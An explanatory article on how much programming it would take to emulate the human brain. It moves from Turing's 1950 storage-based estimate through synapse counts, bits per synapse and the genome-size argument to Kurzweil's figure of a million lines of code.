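# Estimates of the software effort needed to emulate the human brain

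## What is counted in a brain and in a software project

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain and build from the scan a computer model that behaves as that brain would. Since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing published a figure, people have estimated how much programming it would take to reproduce a human brain, whether in this strict sense or a looser one. Their estimates range from about a million lines of code to trillions, and from thousands of person-years of work to billions. A person-year is the work one person does in a year.

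Nobody has written a program that emulates the human brain, so all estimates of the effort are inferred from things people can count. These are the brain's cells, the connections between them and the letters of the genome, along with the lines of code in software projects and the time programmers take to write them.

### Three tasks that go under one name

The strictest task is to emulate one particular brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, gives the usual description of how to do this, which is to scan the brain's structure in detail and then build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means imitating the low-level workings of another machine or program. Unlike a simulation, which only has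 to match the outward results, an emulation has to produce them by the same internal steps.

The roadmap also defines the distinction in symbols. Let the original have a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and let the model have a state X(t) that changes by a rule F. The model simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if F and f are also the same rule once the states of the two systems are matched. No model of a brain could pass this test exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system the smallest difference in starting state grows over time. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the model stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

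Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model (a program that learns the statistical patterns of text) trained on someone's diary. Such a model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They also require a "whole" brain emulation to include at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons.

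Emulation is attractive as a programming job because the programmers may not need to know how a brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a hypothesis. On their account, the team needs a database of low-level facts about the particular brain, such as the shapes of its neurons and the location, size and type of its synapses, along with the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The team could finish without knowing why a given piece of cortex is organised the way it is.

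Writing software with the brain's innate design is a different task. Innate design is the information that shapes a brain before it learns anything, so the finished program would be closer to a newborn than to any particular person, with everything still to learn. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and much less of it from clever learning than AI researchers tend to suppose. For instance, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Humans perhaps rely on learning more than any other animal, and what is innate in them is hard to separate from what is learned. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn which faces belong to whom.

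The least constrained task is to build, by any method, human-level AI, meaning a system that can do the intellectual work people do. This requires neither a brain scan nor a theory of how brains develop. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that the most efficient ways to perform the brain's tasks need not resemble the brain's own methods. In 2008, however, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear measure of how far off success was.

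A faithful emulation of a competent adult's brain could do that adult's intellectual work, so building one would also produce human-level AI. An emulation of a newborn's brain would need years of learning before it could do the same work. A system that did this work by other means would not need to model anyone's brain.

### Neurons, synapses and base pairs

The number of neurons, or nerve cells, in a human brain is usually rounded to 10¹¹ (100 billion). AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, uses this figure in *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015). The true number is probably somewhat lower, and less certain than the figure's popularity suggests. According to Goriely's *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), published totals ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, and 100 billion became the standard figure around 1991 with no clear study behind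 it. Most papers now cite 86 billion, a 2009 figure based on four male brains. Goriely calculated that such a small and varied sample supports only a 95 percent confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Differences in age, sex and brain weight do not clearly explain the gap.

Lent (2025), whose group did the later study, defended the established figure against this criticism in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, but advised caution in using it. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* adds some support from a different technique. It reports microscope-based counts for the cerebrum of four Danish subjects and finds that the 2009 results, excluding the cerebellum, fall within the normal range. The dispute is small for present purposes, since its extremes,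 61 and 99 billion, differ by a factor of 1.6.

Synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another, are much harder to count. AI Impacts estimates that the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ of them. The estimate starts with the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which has about 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in total. The neocortex takes up about 80 percent of the brain's volume but uses only about 44 percent of its energy. If the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴. If it is proportional to energy use, the whole brain has about 2.3 times as many, or 3.2 × 10¹⁴.

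The evidence for this estimate is thin, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Its researchers had not examined the underlying studies of the neocortex and knew of no convincing figure for the density of synapses elsewhere. Textbook values for the cortex alone range from 0.6 to 2.4 × 10¹⁴. One common larger figure, 7 × 10¹⁴, seems to come from applying the neocortical average of 7,000 synapses per neuron to all 100 billion neurons, although most neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of synapses each. The counting method can also change the total by a factor of two. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies neurons by synapses per neuron and then halves the product, because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Most writers on brain software round the number of synapses to 10¹⁴.

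The size of the genome is the one quantity here that biologists know almost exactly. The gapless sequence in *The complete sequence of a human genome* has 3,054,815,472 base pairs of nuclear DNA. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence takes about 6.1 billion bits, or 764 million bytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the content of an old compact disc.

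Those bytes limit how much design a brain can inherit. The limit is generous, since it treats every base pair as useful and assigns all of them to the brain. Yet storing even one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a full list of connections in the cortex alone would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, exceeding the genome's capacity by five to six orders of magnitude.

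A small animal's genome is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table with an entry for every possible pair of them needs about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds up to 200 million. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must hold rules for producing them. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

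### Lines of code, function points and person-years

Programmers most often measure a program's size in lines of code, the lines of text in its source files. *Estimating Software Size*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, says this method predominates largely because many organisations keep line counts from finished projects. The guide also warns that counts vary considerably with the programming language and the counting rules, and that many sizing methods have no standards body to set such rules.

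The measured size of the Linux kernel, the core part of the operating system that shares out the hardware among programs, depends heavily on how lines are counted. In June 2026 the technology writer sk ran four counting tools on the same copy of the kernel and reported the results in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. The crudest tool counted 43.2 million lines in total. Two tools that separate code from comments and blank lines each counted about 32.4 million lines of code, and the fourth counted 30.5 million because it overlooked one family of files by default. Much of the kernel supports particular devices, and a single family of graphics drivers accounts for about 6.35 million lines.

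The first version of the Linux kernel, in 1991, had 10,239 lines of code according to the Linux Foundation's *Anniversary of First Linux Kernel Release*, and by 2015 the total had passed 19 million. It reached 40 million early in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025). Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, had about 25 million lines when the kernel had about 21 million. Git, which programmers use to track versions of their work, is far smaller, at 607,427 lines in Open Hub's *Estimated Cost*.

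Function points are meant to measure software by what it does for its users rather than by the length of its code. An analyst counts items such as the inputs the software accepts, the outputs it produces and the files it maintains, and weights each by its complexity. The same payroll system might take twice as many lines in one language as in another, but its function point count would be the same. An analyst can also count function points from a list of requirements, before anyone has written any code.

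Software effort is measured in person-months or person-years. Ten people working for two years put in twenty person-years. The standard formula that Open Hub applies is meant to include design, specification, review and management as well as coding. It gives 167 person-years for Git's 607,427 lines of code, or about 3,600 lines per person-year. A teaching example from Old Dominion University gives 40 person-months for 10,000 lines, or 3,000 lines per person-year. Both figures come from formulas, not recorded hours. Open Hub cautions that the formula was made for large institutional projects, which often don't compare well with open-source ones.

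### Programs and the data they read

A navigation app includes a program, which is the instructions for finding a short route between two points and drawing it on a screen. It also includes a map, a long list of roads, junctions and speed limits that the program reads. Adding all the roads of Brazil adds millions of entries to the map, but the program can stay the same length.

A connectome, the map of connections between neurons in a nervous system, is data in the same sense. So are the parameters of an artificial neural network, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. In a network where every neuron connects to every other, Zador counts one parameter for each of N neurons and N² for the connections. A thousand neurons then need 1,001,000 parameters and ten thousand need about 100 million, but the same short program can run both. In Sandberg and Bostrom's recipe for emulation,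 the database of facts about a brain is likewise data, and the rules that update its state are the program.

In practice, the boundary between code and data is unclear. The 32.4 million lines of code in Linux include about 607,000 lines in a format for storing data, and many of the graphics-driver files are machine-generated tables. The word "software" is also used in different ways. When Carlsmith writes of the "software" needed to match the brain, he includes trained models as well as handwritten programs, so he counts the parameters as software. An estimate of programming effort would leave them out unless somebody has to type them in.

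### From a count to a number of years

Behind the estimates lies a chain of four steps, though few authors write out all of them:

1. Choose something to count in the brain, such as synapses or the base pairs of the genome.
2. Convert that count into a program size, usually in lines of code.
3. Divide the size by what one programmer produces in a year, which gives the work in person-years.
4. Divide the work by the number of programmers, which gives the time in years.

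In one line:

years = (items in the brain × lines per item) ÷ (lines per person-year × programmers)

One of the tools that sk ran on the Linux kernel does the last two steps automatically. For 32.45 million lines of code, it estimated that writing the kernel from scratch would take about 595 people 220 months, or a little over 18 years. That is some 10,900 person-years, at roughly 3,000 lines per person-year.

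For those two steps, an estimator can consult records of finished software. No such records exist for the conversion from brain to program, so each author has had to propose a rate, such as one line of code per synapse.

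## Turing's estimate of 1950: sixty programmers for fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed how much storage a computer would need to converse convincingly, then calculated how long a team of programmers would take to fill it. He used the simplest conversion, counting one digit of program for each digit of storage.

The conversation was part of what he called the imitation game. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then changed the players to a computer and a human. The interrogator may ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, but cannot see or hear the players. Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying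 the players correctly after five minutes.

### Storage as a measure of program size

Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can be in, which is the number of binary digits needed to record its state. A wheel that can stop in three positions has a capacity of about 1.6. A stack of 100 sheets of paper, each with room for 50 lines of 30 decimal digits, holds 150,000 decimal digits, or about 498,000 binary digits. Turing put the capacity of the computer at Manchester University, where he worked, at 165,000 binary digits, about a third of the stack's capacity.

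A computer like the Manchester one keeps its instructions in the same store as its data, so its storage capacity sets the maximum length of a program. Turing treated this maximum as the program's actual length.

Turing reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, without saying whose they were, and inclined to the lower values. He had already put the figure at about 10¹⁰ in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He thought the brain probably used most of this storage to retain visual impressions, and only a very small fraction for the higher types of thinking. He would therefore be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he gave the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as 2 × 10⁹. He offered no calculation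 for the 10⁹ figure, so it is best read as an informed guess.

### Three thousand person-years

Turing said that he was producing about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

1,000 digits × 60 workers × 50 years × 365 days = 1.095 × 10⁹ digits

If the digits are binary and the programmers work every day of the year, sixty people would write just over 10⁹ digits in fifty years, or 3,000 person-years. With 250 working days a year, the same program would take 4,000 person-years.

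The other storage figures in his paper can go through the same sum. The table scales each of them from Turing's own result.

| Storage in binary digits | What Turing said of it | Person-years | Time for sixty workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | practicable with the techniques of 1950 | 30 | 6 months |
| 10⁹ | enough for the imitation game | 3,000 | 50 years |
| 10¹⁰ | lowest estimate for the brain | 30,000 | 500 years |
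| 10¹⁵ | highest estimate for the brain | 3 billion | 50 million years |

The two estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 100,000, and so do the answers in person-years, because the rest of the calculation is the same. The whole difference comes from the first step, when the estimator decides what to count in the brain and how much of it there is. No plausible correction to the typing speed or the number of working days would change the answer nearly as much. If Turing had started from the high estimate and still allotted a tenth of the brain's storage to the game, he would have needed 300 million person-years.

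Turing's program would have been large even by present standards. An instruction on the Manchester computer took 20 binary digits, so 10⁹ digits is about 50 million instructions, while the Linux kernel has some 32 million lines of code. The comparison is loose because one line of modern code usually does the work of several machine instructions. Turing's rate comes to 50 instructions a day, or about 18,000 a year, which is five to six times the number of lines a year assumed in the standard formulas. This is why his total is well below the 10,900 person-years estimated for the kernel.

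### Typing and knowing what to type

Turing's estimate assumed that nothing went into the waste-paper basket. Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks Turing must have been well aware from his own programming that plenty of work does. If the team threw away half of what it wrote, the total would double to 6,000 person-years. The estimate also assumes that sixty people could keep up Turing's own pace for fifty years and lose no time coordinating with one another.

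It is odd that Turing held output constant, because elsewhere he expected programmers to hand over part of their work to the computer. In his 1947 lecture (reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, 2004), he predicted that as soon as a programming technique became stereotyped, someone could write instructions for the computer to carry it out. Any such help would raise a programmer's output above a thousand digits a day, and the gains would have fifty years to accumulate.

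Equating storage with program text is a more serious weakness, because a short program can do a great deal. Turing explained why in the same 1950 paper. A mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning can ask him each day, or she can put up one notice in the hall that he reads whenever he leaves for school. Programs constantly reuse instructions in this second way, so the amount they do has no fixed relation to their length. Turing had also written a program for the Manchester computer that took up 1,000 units of storage, a day's work at his usual rate, and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would respond to an untried number.

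In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a BBC radio talk, Turing gave another reason why length is an unreliable guide to effort. He compared programming a computer to behave like a brain with writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The writer is short of paper, which stands for storage, but the more fundamental trouble is that he doesn't know what to write. Sixty people could type 10⁹ digits in fifty years only if somebody already knew which digits to type. The 1950 estimate leaves out the research needed to find this out, and Turing told his listeners that very little of it had yet been done.

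Turing was not firmly committed to his storage figures. In the same talk, he said that imitating a brain would probably need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. Given the capacity he had reported for that computer a year earlier, the minimum is about 1.65 × 10⁷ binary digits, which sixty people could type in ten months. This is about a sixtieth of his earlier figure of 10⁹, though the two are consistent because he said "at least".

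### A program for conversation

The 3,000 person-years would not have produced a whole brain emulation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges describes the 10⁹ digits as the storage for a limited simulation of intelligence. The figure is lower than every estimate Turing reported for the brain because he deliberately left out most of the brain, including its visual memories. An emulation of a particular person would have to include those memories, so by Turing's method it would take between 30,000 and 3 billion person-years (the last two rows of the table) if programmers had to type in the contents of the brain by hand.

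Turing saw very little point in copying the brain's parts. In a 1948 report, he accepted that engineers could build fairly accurate electrical models of nerves, but he compared this to putting a lot of work into cars that walked on legs instead of using wheels.

### The child machine

Turing wrote of his own estimate that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers writing an adult mind have to supply all three. They could instead write a program that simulates a child's mind, and then teach it.

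Turing supposed that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Programmers would have to write only the mechanism, and teaching would fill the sheets. He did not say how long the child program would be. If it took up one percent of the 10⁹ digits, the sixty workers could write it in about six months instead of fifty years. Teaching the program would be additional work, and he assumed as a first approximation that it would take about as much as teaching a human child.

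Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two. He likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. Still, each failed design uses up some programming and teaching. His first estimate had assumed no wasted work, and he gave no figure for the number of attempts this method would take.

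Teaching also has to get a great deal of information into the machine. Turing pointed out that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot take in more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. Filling 10⁹ binary digits this way over twenty years of sixteen-hour days would take more than two signals every second. He concluded that the teacher would also need "unemotional" channels, through which the machine could receive orders in some language.

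Programmers could make the child machine as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logical inference. With the second option, definitions and propositions would largely fill the machine's store, so programmers would again have to do much of the typing.

Turing had some idea of what the simple kind might look like. His 1948 report describes networks of identical units, connected at random, that a trainer could organise for a task by switching connections on and off. He suggested that an infant's cortex is a machine of this sort. Turing worked on these networks with pencil and paper. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark at MIT ran the first computer simulation of a trainable network in 1954, teaching one with at most 128 units to recognise simple patterns.

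### Typed and learned programs since 1950

According to Muggleton, hand programming dominated artificial intelligence until the mid-1980s. Its best products were expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists to problems such as medical diagnosis. Their growth stalled because it was expensive to keep experts involved in writing and maintaining large sets of rules. Then Ryszard Michalski showed, with a system for soybeans, that a program could learn such rules from observations, and that the learned rules could be more accurate than the specialists. This supports Turing's judgment that programming by hand was the slow way, though his reason was the number of digits to be typed, whereas the later difficulty was mostly in getting knowledge from experts.

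Muggleton was less hopeful about machines that start from blank sheets. He thought they could effectively learn only fairly small pieces of knowledge, and he favoured building in logic and background knowledge, which he took to be Turing's own preference. Large language models have since learned much more than small pieces. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Their values were set by training, and nobody would have known them beforehand. At eight binary digits each, they take up 8 × 10¹² digits, which would take more than 20 million person-years to type at Turing's rate.

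Kimi K2 is also about 8,000 times the size that Turing thought sufficient for the imitation game. He may still have been right about the game, because such models also write software and answer questions in many languages, and nobody has established the smallest size needed for five minutes of conversation. His confidence that engineers would supply the storage was justified, since ordinary personal computers had passed 10⁹ binary digits by 2000. Muggleton credits him with foreseeing a gigabyte by the end of the century, but 10⁹ binary digits is only an eighth of that.

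His assumptions about teaching have held up less well. Some researchers do try to raise a machine like an infant. Proudfoot (2017) describes roboticists who hope to build one that can point, smile and recognise its carer's face. But language models learn mainly by predicting text, and they need vastly more of it than a child encounters. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Turing also thought that computers would probably not need to be faster than they were in 1950. Even at one token a second, far faster than any machine he had at Manchester could manage, a computer would have needed about 490,000 years to read that text once.

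## Counting synapses as lines of code

Turing started from the brain's storage, but an estimate can also start from its complexity. An operating system takes millions of lines of code and the brain is far more complicated, so a program for the brain ought to be far longer. A former programmer made this argument in a 2012 blog post, *The hard and the really hard*. The post has no special authority, but it is a clear example of the argument. It says that duplicating all the brain's functions "might take billions to trillions of lines of code", at $50 to $100 a line.

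The blogger based the prices on experience, having cost an employer about $400 a day and written at least 50 lines of FORTRAN a day, or $8 a line. The post mentions an old IBM finding that an ordinary programmer finishes only three lines a day, which would be $133 a line at the same daily cost. The blogger settled on $50 to $100 a line for large teams. At those prices, the 12 million lines of the Android phone system would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion. The post puts the actual cost at close to $1 billion.

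The post's program sizes are less reliable. It lists Linux at 200 million lines, which must include much more than the kernel, since the kernel had only about 19 million lines three years later.

### One line for every synapse

The blogger did not explain how to estimate the number of lines from the brain, and never mentioned synapses in the post. A trillion lines would be ten for each neuron, or one for every 180 to 320 synapses. If every synapse needs its own line, as in the strict version of the argument, the program would have 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ lines by AI Impacts' count of synapses. That is as long as 3.6 to 6.4 million copies of Windows Vista, which had 50 million lines according to the post.

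The table adds the cost at the blogger's prices and the work at 3,000 lines per person-year, the rate in the standard formulas.

| Version of the estimate | Lines of code | Cost | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, low end | 10⁹ | $50 to $100 billion | 330,000 |
| Blog post, high end | 10¹² | $50 to $100 trillion | 330 million |
| One line per synapse | 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | $9 to $32 quadrillion | 60 to 107 billion |

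In the last row, all 8 billion people on Earth would have to write code for between 7 and 13 years.

### One rule and a long table of numbers

A simple brain simulator works in small steps of time. At each step it finds the neurons that have just fired. For every connection leaving one of those neurons, it reads the connection's strength from a table and adds it to the input of the neuron at the other end. Then it checks which neurons have received enough input to fire in their turn. Only the second of these operations involves synapses, and it fits in one line:

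input to neuron j = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if neuron i has just fired and 0 otherwise, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from i to j. The programmer writes the rule once, and the computer applies it to every connection. With ten times as many synapses, the table is ten times as long and the simulation needs more computing power, but the rule stays the same. A more realistic model would store several numbers for each synapse and use a longer rule, which would still apply to all of them.

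People have already run simulations that would have been impossible to program if every synapse needed its own line of code. In 2013, researchers in Japan and Germany simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on a Japanese supercomputer. Futurism's *for one second a supercomputer mimicked the human brain* reports that each synapse took up 24 bytes of memory, or about 250 terabytes in total, and that the machine needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. At one line per synapse, the program would have taken about 3.5 billion person-years to write.

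An earlier IBM simulation had about 10 trillion synapses. According to Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011), it ran on 147,456 processors with a gigabyte of working memory each, which is at most about 15 bytes per synapse. Neither simulation was an emulation, because nobody had a map of a human brain's connections to load. The simulations show that a program need not get longer as the number of synapses grows, but not how long a faithful program would be.

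*Henry Markham, Ray Kurzweil and the Artificial Brain* (2016), another blog post, makes a more extreme comparison with the same flaw. It likens the brain's computing power to that of 10 trillion tiny computers, each with an operating system of millions of lines. Taken as a measure of programming effort, this would be at least 10¹⁹ lines of code, but if all the computers run the same operating system, programmers only need to write it once.

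### A language model's code and its parameters

The program that runs a language model can be very small compared with the model's data. Meta released the parameters of its Llama 2 models in 2023, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a C program that runs them. SourceForge's *llama2 c.mirror* gives the program's length as 700 lines, while a set of technical notes, *llama2.c*, counts about 973 lines in the same file. In practice, the program can handle models of up to about 7 billion parameters, or roughly 7 to 10 million parameters per line of code.

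Meta's own software is a more direct example, because it runs models of different sizes. The Llama 2 instructions on GitHub cover versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The user can switch from the smallest to the largest, which is ten times the size, without writing new code, by naming a different folder of parameters and raising the number of parallel processes from one to eight.

Programs for older models can be even shorter. Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote one that runs OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 in about 3,100 bytes of C, roughly a page of prose. These counts leave out the compiler and the operating system, which have millions of lines, but both already exist and neither gets longer when the model has more parameters.

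The code that trains a model can be short too. Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a small GPT-2-like model in 200 lines of Python, and he describes everything beyond them as "just efficiency". *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) notes that it may oversimplify to say that the core technology of modern AI fits in such a script. Training a large model quickly on thousands of processors takes much more code, but the extra code is there to speed up the work, and nobody writes a line for each parameter.

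Stephen Downes, a writer on education, similarly guessed in *How Many Lines of Computer Code are Required to Simulate the Human Brain?* that far fewer than a million lines would be enough, but that the program would have to learn in a stimulating environment, as people do. Such a program would reproduce a brain's innate design rather than emulate a particular adult's brain.

The comparison with language models is limited because engineers designed the artificial connections to be alike, so that one rule would work for all of them, whereas biologists have to discover how alike real synapses are. Researchers also spent decades working out which few hundred lines to write in the short programs.

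### How much data the synapses hold

If synapses are data, their number determines the size of a file, and measurements of real synapses help estimate that size. The best-known figure, 4.7 bits per synapse, comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* by Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015). They examined a block of tissue six thousandths of a millimetre across from the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. Most synapses there sit on spines, small knobs on a neuron's receiving branches, and larger spines generally have stronger synapses.

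Bartol and colleagues needed to know how precisely the brain sets a spine's size. They looked for places where the same incoming fibre touched the same branch twice. Two such synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference between them is a sign of imprecision. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the partners were nearly identical, with a typical variation of 8.3 percent around their mean. Spine sizes overall varied by a factor of 60. The number of sizes that an observer could tell apart across this range is

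N = log(60) ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × z) ≈ 26

where z, about 1.015, comes from requiring the observer to be right 69 percent of the time. Recording one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024), by several members of the same group, revised the figure. They sorted the measured spines into bins, starting a new bin whenever a spine differed too much from the smallest one in the current bin, and found 24 sizes. If all sizes were equally common, a synapse would hold 4.59 bits, but some are more common than others, which reduces the figure to 4.1. The old method had assumed that sizes filled the whole range without gaps, and it was sensitive to unusual spines. Adding a single large spine from an earlier study raised the old method's count from 26 sizes to 39, but the new method's only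 from 24 to 25.

A different statistical method gives lower values. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports between 1.9 and 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals, and 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus.

At the revised estimate of 4.1 to 4.59 bits per synapse, the strengths of all the synapses in a human brain would fill 92 to 184 terabytes, or 0.7 to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bits. This is close to the highest estimate of the brain's storage capacity that Turing reported in 1950. The lowest published value, 1.9 bits per synapse, would reduce the total to 43 terabytes. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) reaches about 350 terabytes from the original 4.7 bits, but only because it assumes that all 86 billion neurons have the 7,000 synapses typical of neurons in the neocortex.

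### What the bits per synapse leave out

These figures cover only a synapse's strength, and a simulator also needs a record of which neurons the synapse connects. *On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates that an identifier for one neuron among 86 billion takes 5 bytes. Its most compact record of a connection uses 9 bytes, or 72 bits, about sixteen times as much as the strength alone. Its fullest record adds the position and size of both sides of the synapse and uses 46 bytes. With AI Impacts' count of synapses, the whole file would take between 1.6 and 15 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). *On human nanoscale synaptome* concludes that Frontier, then the most powerful supercomputer, could handle such a map if neurons averaged between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses each.

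A more efficient encoding could make the file smaller. As *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* explains, recording a choice among n possible targets takes log₂ n bits. Picking one neuron from the whole brain therefore takes about 36 bits, compared with only 10 for one of a thousand within reach. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* adopts estimates of 5 to 10 bits for wiring and strength together, then divides by ten to allow for redundancy.

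Multiplying bits per synapse by the number of synapses assumes that each synapse's strength is independent of the others. Where strengths are related, some of the information is redundant and the total is smaller. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) derives formulas for the information held by single connections, pairs and larger groups in idealised memory networks, not in brain tissue.

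Including other omitted details would make the file larger. Samavat and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a synapse may also store information in its chemistry or in structures they did not measure. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) allows about 6 bytes per synapse for a description that includes its position on the neuron, its timing and the state of both sides. Samavat and colleagues' measurements come from a tiny sample of one region in young adult rats, and the amount stored can change. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* finds that it increased in another part of the rat hippocampus after stimulation that strengthens synapses.

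All these corrections change the size of the file. The program would have to change only if the missing properties called for new rules.

### When the program would grow with the brain

Program size could grow with the number of synapses if there were a huge number of synapse types and each needed its own rule. If each rule took 100 lines, a thousand types would need 100,000 lines, a small program by modern standards. Reaching 1.8 × 10¹⁴ lines would require 1.8 trillion types, one for every hundred synapses in the brain. The genome's 6.1 billion bits could not specify that many types separately. Experience creates further differences between synapses, but a program can usually store these as values used by a shared rule.

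Even very complicated synapses do not each need their own description. In *The Human Connectome*, the blogger Wyrd Smythe imagines billions of synapses sharing a state that takes thousands of bits to describe. The program can store that description once in a table, and each synapse then needs only a short number that points to it.

The estimate is easier to defend if people have to deal with connections one at a time. Software that traces neurons through brain images makes mistakes that people have to correct. If every synapse needed one minute of a person's attention, the work would take 1.5 to 2.7 billion person-years, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. This work would not be programming, but it would still be part of the effort needed for an emulation. If software reduced the share of synapses that people had to check, the total would fall proportionally.

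The blogger's own proposal was to reproduce the brain's functions by "the software development route", which might mean programming each ability by hand instead of copying synapses. The length of the program would then depend on how many separate mechanisms the programmers had to supply, and the number of synapses would be little help in estimating it. In Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science?*, the physicist Luís Bettencourt points out that the brain constantly attends to some features and ignores others, so a model of vision needs the right theory of these mechanisms as well as simulated neurons and synapses. The blogger saw a similar difficulty with consciousness, because philosophers had not produced anything programmers could use as a target.

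## Counting the brain's innate design: the genome and the cortex

The 10¹⁴ synapses in a human brain differ from person to person, but every brain grows from a single cell, using a genome that would fit on a compact disc. The size of the genome might therefore limit how much design programmers have to supply before their program can start learning. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used this argument in 2010 to estimate that about a million lines of code would be needed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar calculation in 2001, and had also counted the divisions of the cortex. Both men were estimating the brain's innate design, excluding what an adult has learned.

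### From 800 million bytes to a million lines

Kurzweil explained his estimate at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of technology, in August 2010. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported the steps for the magazine Wired:

1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which is about 800 million bytes.
2. Lossless compression, which removes redundancy without losing any content, reduces this to about 50 million bytes.
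3. About half of that describes the brain, leaving 25 million bytes.
4. 25 million bytes is about a million lines of code.

The last step implies 25 bytes, or typed characters, per line. A million lines is 1/32 the length of the Linux kernel. At the standard rate of 3,000 lines per person-year, writing them would take about 330 person-years, a ninth of Turing's figure.

According to Ganapati, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who ran a laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that about a million lines might be enough. Ganapati reports no calculation by Sejnowski, so his agreement is expert opinion rather than new evidence. Four months earlier, in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, Sejnowski (2010) had written that people should be able to build remarkable devices once they understood how brains work.

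Kurzweil said that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it and gave it knowledge. The simulation would also need far more memory than the program's million lines of code take up. Ganapati cites an estimate by Dharmendra Modha of IBM that a brain simulation would need 3.2 petabytes, about 130 million times Kurzweil's 25 million bytes.

His figure has changed over the years. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that a genome of "only twelve million bytes" specified the brain. At 25 bytes per line, that would be 480,000 lines of code.

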